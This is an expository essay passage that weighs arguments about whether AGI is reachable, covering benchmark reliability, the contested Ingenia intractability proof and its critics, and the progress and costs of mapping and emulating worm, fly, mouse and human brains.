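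Landgrebe and Smith try to cover this gap by saying the limit also applies to optimisation algorithms that people develop, such as the ones that train language models. But those algorithms find patterns that no human mathematician has written down, so a limit on human mathematicians doesn't obviously apply to them. To show that it does, they would have to fall back on the argument about training error, which shows only that success isn't guaranteed.

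### Evidence from programming tests

One objection to the argument is that AI systems already do well on tests of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith respond that these tests are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, in which AI systems try to fix 2,294 problems reported in real software projects, and each fix is checked using the project's own tests. The best systems scored nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked.

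In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that some leading models could reproduce the official solutions to certain problems, presumably because those solutions had been in the models' training data.

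Memorising the answers raises a system's score, but tests that reject correct solutions, as some of these did, lower it. The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust the exact scores, but it doesn't show that they all overstate what the systems can do, or by how much.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast these results with SWE-bench Pro, a newer test whose designers tried to ensure that systems had not already seen the answers. Leading models scored roughly 23 per cent when it came out in 2025, whereas comparable models scored above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. They warn that some of the gap arose because the newer tasks were also longer and harder.

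The 23 per cent figure was badly out of date by October 2026. In July OpenAI had reported a score of 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, though it judged about 30 per cent of the tasks to be broken. If both figures cover the same tasks, at least about a third of the broken tasks must have been counted as solved, so the new score isn't a precise measure of ability. But broken tasks can't easily explain the rise, since they were presumably just as broken when models were scoring 23 per cent. Memorised answers and better programming could each explain part of it.

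Landgrebe and Smith also blame AI-written code for high error rates and for outages at Amazon in March 2026. They add in a footnote that language models are very effective for programming if people carefully review the models' output. This is a substantial concession, because people also review code written by other people.

Besides the memorised solutions, Landgrebe and Smith cite similar problems with other tests. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues found that some commercial models could guess answer options that the researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one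 once people make it a target.

They don't claim that any of this proves their case. A flawed test can't show whether an ability is present, and they say it would be a mistake to treat the failures of particular tests as proof that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They also accept that models still solve some of the problems on tests designed to prevent memorisation, though the models do worse on those tests.

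### Unfamiliar games

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences that were absent from their training data. They expect this to show up in tests that use new, non-ergodic material, keep changing, and resist attempts to train for them.

ARC-AGI-3 meets some of these conditions. It places an AI system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, bases its official scores on a set it keeps private.

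The best score when the test came out in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 30.16 per cent. In September it published two scores for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, which is the fairer comparison with other companies' models, and 99.9 per cent with software that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with during a game.

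The difference between the September scores shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model. The lower figure is the better guide to what the model can do without OpenAI's features. But even 62.7 per cent fits poorly with the prediction that machines can't cope with unfamiliar material, and the rise took only six months. However, OpenAI could have trained its model on similar games once the format was known, which would make the material more familiar than it looks. The foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

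In their book, Landgrebe and Smith attributed DeepMind's success at the board game Go to a confined setting governed entirely by rules. They could say the same about the games in ARC-AGI-3, which the October paper doesn't discuss. This would be fair up to a point, since working out an unfamiliar game is much easier than looking after a class of five-year-olds. But the Go program didn't have to work out its goal, and a system that can do that in a new environment has some of the flexibility they say machines lack. If they rule out every test with fixed rules, they will need to describe a test they would accept and check that people can pass it.

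## The disputed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith argued that training can't guarantee success in unfamiliar situations. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) goes much further and claims to prove mathematically that nobody can train a human-like AI system in a realistic amount of time.

Unlike Penrose's argument, the proof assumes that human thinking is computable, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. The proof is meant to show that nobody could find that program by learning from data. If the proof is right, training cannot produce human-like AI in practice, although nothing about intelligence is inaccessible in principle.

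### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Otherwise, the problem is intractable. When n is 60, a method that takes n³ steps needs 216,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps, such as trying every combination of true and false for the n variables in a logical formula, needs about a billion billion. An intractable problem can still be computable, and small cases of it may be easy.

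Some problems seem hard to solve but easy to check. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where anyone can check a completed grid but finding one may take trial and error. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly form a class called NP, and those it can solve quickly form a class called P. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they were the same, some algorithm could break today's encryption and find mathematical proofs automatically.

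A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that learning to behave like a person is NP-hard, so their conclusion depends on the widely held belief that some problems in NP have no fast method.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a human-like AI system. Ingenia can use any existing or future machine-learning method at no cost. The data consist of situations paired with what people did in them, and contain no errors or bias.

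Each situation s is a string of n binary digits, and each behaviour is a shorter or longer string of fixed length. The pairs come from a distribution 𝒟, which determines how often each one occurs. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

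The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. The extra term ε(n) can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like in any given situation, so random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If situations are 100 digits long and ε(n) is 1/n², the program only needs to succeed 1.01 per cent of the time. Ingenia also needs only a similarly small chance of finding such a program.

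Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They also let Ingenia limit the search to programs that run quickly, so any difficulty is in finding the program, not running it. They argue that the real problem must be at least as hard as Ingenia's, because real engineers have worse data and higher standards.

### A hidden rule or coin tosses

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, they use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Suppose someone produces strings of three digits and labels each one 0 or 1:

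| String | Label |
|---|---|
| 010 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 |

The label may always be the middle digit, or the person may be tossing a coin each time and these four examples may match by luck. A few more examples would settle it. But if the strings had a thousand digits and the rule could be any program of 200 binary digits, there would be more than 10⁶⁰ programs to consider. Some rules are also so complicated that their labels look exactly like coin tosses to anyone who hasn't found the rule.

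In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver can ask for as many labelled examples as there is time to read, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of length at most k gets every label right, or no program of that length is right with probability greater than

1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c))

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks so fast as n grows that it makes almost no difference. The solver has to say which of the two is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, even though the two possibilities could hardly be more different.

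### The proof

Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction. They suppose that a fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning, then show how to use M to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

For example, suppose that whenever a suitable program exists, M has a one-in-ten chance of finding a program that is right at least 60 per cent of the time. Someone could then proceed as follows.

1. Treat each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour", and set K equal to k.
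2. Run M fifty times, which produces fifty programs.
3. Test each program on 2,000 new examples.
4. If the best program gets more than 55 per cent of them right, answer that there is a rule. Otherwise, answer that there isn't.

If there is a rule, the probability that all fifty runs fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If there is no rule, every program will be right about half the time, and it is very unlikely that any of them will reach 55 per cent on 2,000 examples by luck. So the answer will be correct more than 99 times in 100.

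If M is fast, so is the whole procedure. But if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no fast procedure can solve it, so M can't exist. The authors call this result the Ingenia theorem.

They conclude from the theorem that training a human-like system would take an astronomical amount of time and data, and that success within the next few decades is extremely unlikely. They also reject building the mind in parts, such as language and planning. If engineers could build and join the parts quickly, they could build the whole quickly, which the theorem rules out.

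### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the proof goes wrong when it applies M to Perfect-vs-Chance. He points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a fast program can draw examples.

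Ingenia only needs a method that can learn human behaviour. Step 1 gives that method strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people. A method could be excellent at learning how people behave but useless at finding hidden rules in strings of digits. Perfect-vs-Chance would then stay as hard as Hirahara proved it to be, and there would be no contradiction.

The proof does work if M has to learn from every distribution that a fast program can generate. But then it shows only that some patterns are easy to produce but infeasible to learn. Guerzhoy says computer scientists have known this since the 1980s.

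Human behaviour is highly structured, and so are the scenes people react to. A chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, and neighbouring parts of a photograph usually belong to the same object. Guerzhoy concludes that many of the distributions the proof covers could not describe people.

To show that the proof must be flawed, he replaces human behaviour in it with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify these photographs. But a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

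In Guerzhoy's other example, a system has to learn whether the average brightness of a picture is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This stays easy however large the pictures are, because the work of averaging grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. Yet the same substitution would "prove" that it is intractable. This example avoids an objection that a defender could raise to the ImageNet one, which is that ImageNet is a single collection of limited size, whereas intractability concerns what happens as problems grow.

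### Hard problems with easy cases

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one that people could make about SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The problem is easy for some kinds of formula.

Suppose a host has rules about who can come to a party. If every rule concerns at most two guests, such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "Bob and Carol can't both come", a computer can quickly find an acceptable guest list or show that there isn't one, even for thousands of guests. If Ann stays home, Bob has to come, so Carol has to stay home, and the computer can keep following the consequences. Rules about three guests are harder, because leaving Ann out may still leave a choice between Bob and Carol.

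NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that no fast method works for every party, but a particular host's party may be easy. Similarly, the Ingenia theorem implies that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but it does not show that they all fail on human behaviour.

This also undermines the claim that Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. The authors made it easier by providing perfect data and setting a very low standard, but harder by requiring M to work on every distribution. Guerzhoy says they therefore haven't shown that the real task is at least as hard.

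The low standard causes another problem for the theorem if 𝒟 really is human behaviour. Almost every random string of digits is gibberish, so the probability of doing something human-like by chance is tiny. A program that answered "I'm not sure" in every situation might give an acceptable answer one time in fifty, which would be far better than chance. Unless the situations where that answer is acceptable became much rarer as n grew, the program would meet Ingenia's standard without being at all intelligent. Yet van Rooij and colleagues say that no existing AI system meets this standard.

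### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy describes several obstacles to repairing the proof, though he doesn't claim that a repair is impossible. Proving a theorem about human behaviour would require a precise mathematical definition of that behaviour, which nobody has. Van Rooij and colleagues do limit the theorem to distributions that a fast program can generate, and Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers this limit important. Guerzhoy replies that it excludes far too little. It still allows, for instance, a distribution in which people mostly utter ungrammatical strings that no real person would say.

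Another possible repair relies on the fact that people can follow instructions. With enough paper, a patient person could compute a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover the input from the output. The data on human behaviour would then include patterns that no method can learn from examples alone.

Guerzhoy answers that people do such calculations in steps, and that the procedure may be easy to learn if the data include those steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key a spy used to encrypt a message, no system could predict the result, but neither could another person. The procedures people carry out may also all be close to ones that programmers have already written as code, which the training data could include.

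A proof would also have to consider inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet suited photographs because it checked every part of a picture for the same small features. No method is best for all patterns, but each pattern that a computer can produce has some method that learns it well.

In the extreme case, a method could ignore its data and print a program that behaves like a person. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that such a program exists, so this method also exists and would be very fast, although nobody knows how to write it. The important question for AI is whether engineers can find a method with enough of the right bias, and a result about the worst case over all distributions doesn't settle that.

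Guerzhoy says that he hasn't proved that people can train a human-like system, and that they may never find the right inductive biases for it. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI is inevitable. But forecasters usually claim only that AGI is likely by some date, which doesn't require proof that it's inevitable.

### The argument since 2024

Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. The same year, van Rooij and Guest repeated the theorem in their article *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* without responding to him, and wrote that the sun would die out before anyone created AGI through machine learning. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's statement about the article, van Rooij said that technology companies "won't even be able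 to get close".

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument based on the fact that people exist. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either the belief that P and NP differ is wrong, or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ.

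This is a good reply to the broad claim in the 2024 paper's abstract that creating systems with human-like cognition is intractable, but a weaker reply to the theorem, because evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour. Children are closer to Ingenia's situation because they learn to behave like the people around them, and they do it within about twenty years from far less data than Ingenia could request. Evolution gave their brains a very strong inductive bias for this, but a computer could in principle have the same bias if thinking is computable.

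### Decoys

Today's AI systems can hold long conversations and write working programs, which seems to conflict with the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues say it doesn't, because these systems are "decoys" that look human-like until someone tests them rigorously. They predict that each claim of human-likeness will fail under closer examination, however much the systems improve.

Some impressive results have looked worse after careful testing. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like can't be testing it critically enough. If they treat every success as a sign of a weak test, no success can count against the theorem. Dismissing successes this way would be reasonable if the proof certainly applied to human behaviour, just as nobody needs to examine each new design for a perpetual motion machine, but whether the proof applies is the point in dispute.

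The word "decoy" is more useful as a warning to psychologists. Van Rooij and Guest compare AI systems to tide tables, which sailors used to predict high tide long before anyone knew that the Moon's gravity caused it. An AI system could likewise predict what people will say without explaining why. Many different sorting methods can also put the same list of names in order, and likewise a system that gives the same answers as a person may work in a completely different way. These arguments are sound whether or not the Ingenia theorem applies to people.

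### Understanding without building

Most people who think the mind is a kind of computation expect someone to build a mind eventually. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that scientists can study the mind as computation but deny that building one is feasible. They use "makeism" to mean the view that building a mind is possible and would be enough to explain it.

They think the theory of computation can help psychologists without anyone building a mind. For example, a psychologist might propose that shoppers compare every possible combination of the products on sale and choose the best. Sixty products have 2⁶⁰ combinations, which is too many for any shopper to compare, so the psychologist would have to revise the theory.

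The Ingenia theorem doesn't support this view's claim that step 5 of the argument for AGI is false for minds. Step 5 is that engineers can build whatever science understands well enough, but the theorem is only about finding a program from examples of behaviour. Someone with a complete, step-by-step theory of human thinking could write it down as a program without searching for one. To conclude that building a human-like mind is out of reach, van Rooij and colleagues must also claim that scientists won't arrive at such a theory quickly.

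Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij (2021) modelled the problem of inferring from a system's behaviour which mental processes could be producing it. Van Rooij and Guest cite this work as proof that generating theories of the mind is intractable, and conclude that cognitive science has to advance slowly, by proposing theories and examining their flaws. But a result about systems in general would not show that human minds are among the hard cases, and scientists can study the brain as well as behaviour.

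### What a sound proof would mean for AI timelines

If someone did prove that learning human behaviour is intractable, forecasters would have a good reason to lower the probability of AGI through training, but they couldn't work out how much to lower it from intractability alone. Suppose one method takes 2^(n/1000) steps, which is exponential, and another takes n¹⁰, which is polynomial. When n is 1,000, the exponential method takes two steps and the polynomial one takes 10³⁰. The exponential method becomes hopeless only for much larger problems. A claim about "the next few decades" would therefore need an estimate of how large human situations are and how fast the number of steps grows at that size.

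Forecasters would also have to check whether the proof applied to the systems they were forecasting. Ingenia's program has to behave as people do. A chess program that always found a better move than any human player would not meet this requirement, because its moves would not be human-like. A system that did every accountant's job without ever making a human mistake might not meet it either. AGI requires human-level ability, which a system could have without behaving like a person.

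Even if the proof is correct, it would not rule out copying a brain, because a brain scan contains information that Ingenia's examples of behaviour leave out. A forecaster who accepted the proof and still expected AGI would have to estimate how soon anyone could scan and simulate a brain.

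## What neuroscience can recover from a chip, a worm and a fly

To understand or copy a brain, people first have to get information out of it. The neuroscientist Mark Humphries doubts that they will ever get enough. In *The limits of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, he argues that we can fully understand the brain only if there is a finite amount to know about it, we can obtain that knowledge, and we can grasp it.

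He gives a reason to doubt each condition. Knowledge may be infinite if, as David Deutsch argues, every good explanation raises a new question about why things are that way. Physics may prevent anyone from recording what matters in a living brain. People may be unable to understand the answer, as Colin McGinn argued about consciousness.

Humphries then supposes that each condition has a probability of 0.79, and multiplies:

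0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.49

So even if each condition is quite likely, neuroscience will probably not lead to a complete understanding of the brain. He chose 0.79 as an illustration, not an estimate.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the conditions are independent, and they probably aren't. For example, if the brain works by a few simple principles, there is less to find out, and it will be easier to obtain and to understand. Given the same three judgements, the probability that all three conditions hold could be anywhere from 0.37, if no two ever failed together, to 0.79, if they always held or failed together.

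A better reason for forecasters to set the calculation aside is that building AGI may not require complete understanding, just as brewers made beer without understanding yeast. Humphries similarly thinks doctors could learn to repair any brain malfunction by predicting how brain activity and behaviour affect each other. He points to AI as an example of how far prediction can get ahead of understanding.

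### What neuroscientists expect

The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025) collects answers from 12 neuroscientists, most of whom think a complete understanding may always be out of reach. Julia Harris couldn't imagine anyone ever being able to say they had understood the brain. Botond Roska expected that even after a full account of the brain's circuits, every cell, gene and protein would still need to be investigated. In Nautilus' *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis*, Jeff Lichtman, a leader in mapping the brain's wiring, answered "No" when asked whether we would ever have a holistic understanding of the brain.

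These are informed opinions, but they concern a more demanding question than the one that matters for AGI. Peter Dayan put the chance of a complete account at essentially zero, but said a much coarser one could still be good enough to predict behaviour and design treatments. Pieter Goltstein thought people would never understand every detail but could certainly understand basic principles. Both views are compatible with the accessibility premise, which concerns only what a builder of AGI would need.

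They also disagreed about what would count as understanding. Dileep George, an AI researcher at DeepMind, thinks it will involve building systems as flexible and sensible as people, then matching those systems to the brain's circuits. One neuroscientist quoted in *What does it mean to understand the brain?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2022) called building a brain the litmus test. If they are right, nobody can finish understanding the brain before starting to build AGI, because building it is part of understanding the brain. Arjun Bharioke, by contrast, wants to be able to look at a circuit of neurons and predict what it will do, and a replica wouldn't satisfy him. He says that neuroscientists don't yet have general rules even for guessing.

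### Neuroscience on a games console

It is hard to tell whether the methods of neuroscience work, because nobody has a correct account of the brain to check the results against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tested the methods on a chip that people already understand.

The idea came from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who had asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells his joke that an engineer would trace the circuit, whereas a biologist would get a hundred radios, snip a transistor out of each and note the funny noises.

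Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which is nearly identical to the chip in Atari's games console. Another team had already removed the chip's packaging with hot acid, photographed it under a microscope and traced its wiring to build a simulation of all 3,510 of its main transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Jonas and Kording ran the simulation as it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

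Students of electrical engineering learn how a chip like this works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and then fetches the next one. An instruction might be to add the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The circuit that adds is made of simpler circuits called logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful analysis of the chip would lead towards this description.

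One method was to damage the chip. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, losing any one of another 200 stopped two, and losing any one of a further 186 stopped only one. A transistor that only the game Donkey Kong needed is not specialised for that game. It does a small job, such as part of an addition, which Donkey Kong happened to need while it was starting up. Someone who found this pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that the part was specialised for the game.

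The other methods had similar problems.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The transistors are all physically the same type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen | A few that seemed strongly "tuned" to brightness | None of these has a direct role in setting the brightness |
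| Look for transistors that switch on together | Almost no relation between pairs, but strong coordination across large groups | How the simple wiring produces this coordination |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computing |
| Test whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Some real influences | Other real influences, including one between two of the chip's number stores during Pitfall |
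| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | What the chip does with the data it reads |

Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram of the chip and a record of everything each transistor did, which no neuroscientist has for any brain. Their analysis still didn't come close to the textbook description of how the chip works. Many of their results resembled published findings about real brains, so findings of that kind are weak evidence that anyone has worked out how a brain computes.

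The wiring diagram still made the simulation possible. The simulation runs the games correctly using only a complete list of connections and the rule by which a transistor switches, with no description of what a register is. This is a small example of the copying route, and it fits Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that copying a system requires low-level facts and local rules, not an explanation of the whole.

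### Whether a brain is enough like a chip

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too quickly from the chip to brains. A small team designed the chip over a few years, whereas brains evolved. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor and behaves partly at random, and other parts of a brain can take over from a damaged one. Parts of the brain may also be more specialised than parts of a chip, in which case damaging them or recording what they respond to would reveal more than it does in a chip. But Jonas and Kording add that some of this specialisation may be an illusion, since researchers who look closely at a brain area often find cells that respond in very different ways.

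Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a different difficulty. An engineer can explain a chip as modules made of smaller modules, but nobody knows whether the brain can be described that way. If it can't, the failure to find the chip's modules is less relevant to neuroscience, but neuroscientists wouldn't know what sort of explanation to look for instead.

The test was also harder than it had to be. Jonas and Kording only studied the chip while it started up three games. They say that disabling transistors would have told them more if they had made the chip repeat a single sum, and that they could have searched for adding circuits if they had known that chips contain them. They conclude that neuroscientists wouldn't understand a microprocessor with their current approaches, not that they couldn't. So the experiment is good evidence against the hope that more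 data will produce a theory by itself, but it isn't evidence that intelligence is inaccessible in principle, because people fully understand the chip that these methods failed to explain.

### Forty years of worm wiring

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of their connections, including about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a chemical that affects another. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that the work took 15 years. The team's computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the task, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They also had to combine images from several worms.

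Four decades later, nobody has simulated everything a worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl. But signals in it went only from the neurons to the body, so its movements couldn't affect its neurons. In BAAIWorm, published in 2024, signals also go from the body back to the neurons. Its worm uses 136 simulated neurons and 96 muscles to zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Unlike real worms, it doesn't learn, sleep or look for a mate.

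The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few worm neurons and have had to guess the rest, partly from other animals. Worm neurons also influence each other without synapses, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. The worm has more than 300 of these, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them.

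Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on worm neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of chemicals released outside synapses. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between genetically identical worms of the same age.

Another approach is to ignore the mechanism and learn to predict the activity. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Based on how quickly errors shrank as they added data, they estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

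A wiring diagram isn't enough to understand the worm without knowing what its 302 neurons do, and for most of the forty years spent on the problem nobody could measure that. Researchers first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, and even now no recording covers 90 per cent of a worm's neurons at once. The field is also small, with fewer than 500 people in the world working directly on brain emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate. Sceptics can reasonably take the slow progress as a sign that the human brain's 86 billion neurons won't be understood soon, but it doesn't show that the missing data are impossible to collect.

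### The fly's brain

In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through thousands of thin slices, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. A 2025 map of a male fly added the nerve cord, which does some of the work of a spinal cord, for a total of about 166,000 neurons.

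Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole brain from the 2024 map. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. In its basic form, the voltage V of such a neuron obeys

τ dV/dt = V₀ − V + I(t)

where V₀ is the resting voltage, I(t) is the input from other neurons, and τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. After firing, the neuron resets. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

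wᵢⱼ = ± W × (number of synapses from i to j)

with a plus sign if the first neuron excites the second and a minus sign if it inhibits it. They predicted the sign from the chemical each neuron seemed to release.

That left one number to fit, W. The team adjusted it until activating the sugar-sensing neurons drove a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts to about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. Then they activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions were correct.

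This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that the wiring contains much of the information that matters. But the predictions mostly concerned feeding and grooming, which the team chose because biologists already knew those circuits well. These behaviors are a small part of what a fly must do to survive. The grooming results are the better test, since the team had used feeding to set W. The model's neurons are also silent until someone activates them, and it leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the slower effects of brain chemicals.

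Two other models from 2024 show what the wiring contributes. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of part of the fly's visual system, extended it to about 45,000 neurons, and trained the unknown connection strengths to detect movement in film clips. Individual model neurons then responded much as the real ones do, and this depended heavily on having the correct wiring. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained a network on the behaviour of 459 pairs of courting flies, without using a wiring diagram. Its activity had a 35 per cent correlation with recordings from real neurons, although it was never trained on such recordings.

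Videos of simulated flies can make brain copying look more advanced than it is. Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues made a detailed virtual fly that walks, flies and steers through winding trenches, but an ordinary trained neural network controls it, not a copy of a fly's brain. A lifelike animation can be evidence of progress in copying brains only if such a copy controls the body.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

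By 2025, the largest piece of mammal brain mapped in comparable detail was a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The map, published that year, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have corrected only a small fraction of the neurons. The sample is about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain. The next projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent.

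A human sample of about the same size, published in 2024, is 0.00007 per cent of a brain. It contains roughly 16,000 identified neurons, and people had fully checked 104 of them.

These maps differ from the "human-scale" simulations that researchers have run on large clusters of computers. Those simulations show that computers can handle nearly as many neurons as a person has, but they aren't copies of a human brain, because they use simplified neurons and don't follow any person's actual wiring.

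### What it would take to copy a human brain

The copying route was largely theoretical when Sandberg and Bostrom set it out in 2008. They distinguished emulation from simulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues explain the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood holiday the diary didn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would reproduce the processes that generated the diary, so it would either remember the holiday or report that it couldn't.

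A copier would have to do three things.

1. Record living brains, to learn how neurons behave and to have something to check the copy against.
2. Preserve a brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them, and trace every neuron and synapse.
3. Build a working model from the results and connect it to a real or simulated body.

Nobody knows how much detail the scan has to capture. Wiring and cell types are almost certainly necessary. Other candidates include the proteins at each synapse, hormones, neuropeptides and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). Electron microscopes show the wiring well but reveal little about the molecules. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that researchers can see individual synapses with an ordinary light microscope. It also lets them label particular proteins.

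The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in today's money for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030 and sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse's whole brain and $100 billion for a person's. A person has about 86 billion neurons, according to the State of Brain Emulation Report's *Research Report* (2025), so the $100 billion threshold is a little over $1 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

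The projection is optimistic. Costs took nearly forty years to fall by a factor of 165, and they would have to fall by another factor of 100 in about five years. Mammal neurons are also larger and more tangled than those of a young fish. But human proofreading has been one of the largest costs, and the latest software has cut some important kinds of error by a factor of ten or more.

Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse's brain to map it would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume. At the same speed and price, imaging one would take 10,000 microscopes about 30 years and cost $600 billion to $900 billion, before any proofreading. Copying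 a human brain therefore depends on much faster methods.

Storage and computing look easier. The images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives, though the best compression so far has shrunk such data by a factor of up to 128. For a model with fairly simple neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would need about 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would fit in the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the best AI chips of 2025. The chips would also have to exchange signals fast enough, which is harder than doing the arithmetic. A more detailed model would need more memory, more computing and faster communication between chips.

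Copying small brains is a much nearer prospect. Zanichelli and colleagues think a faithful copy could be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars, for animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees.

### Practical obstacles and possible limits

The cost of slicing, photographing and tracing a brain is a practical obstacle. Preserved tissue doesn't change, so a team can take as long as it likes, repeat its work and wait for better microscopes, more storage and faster computers.

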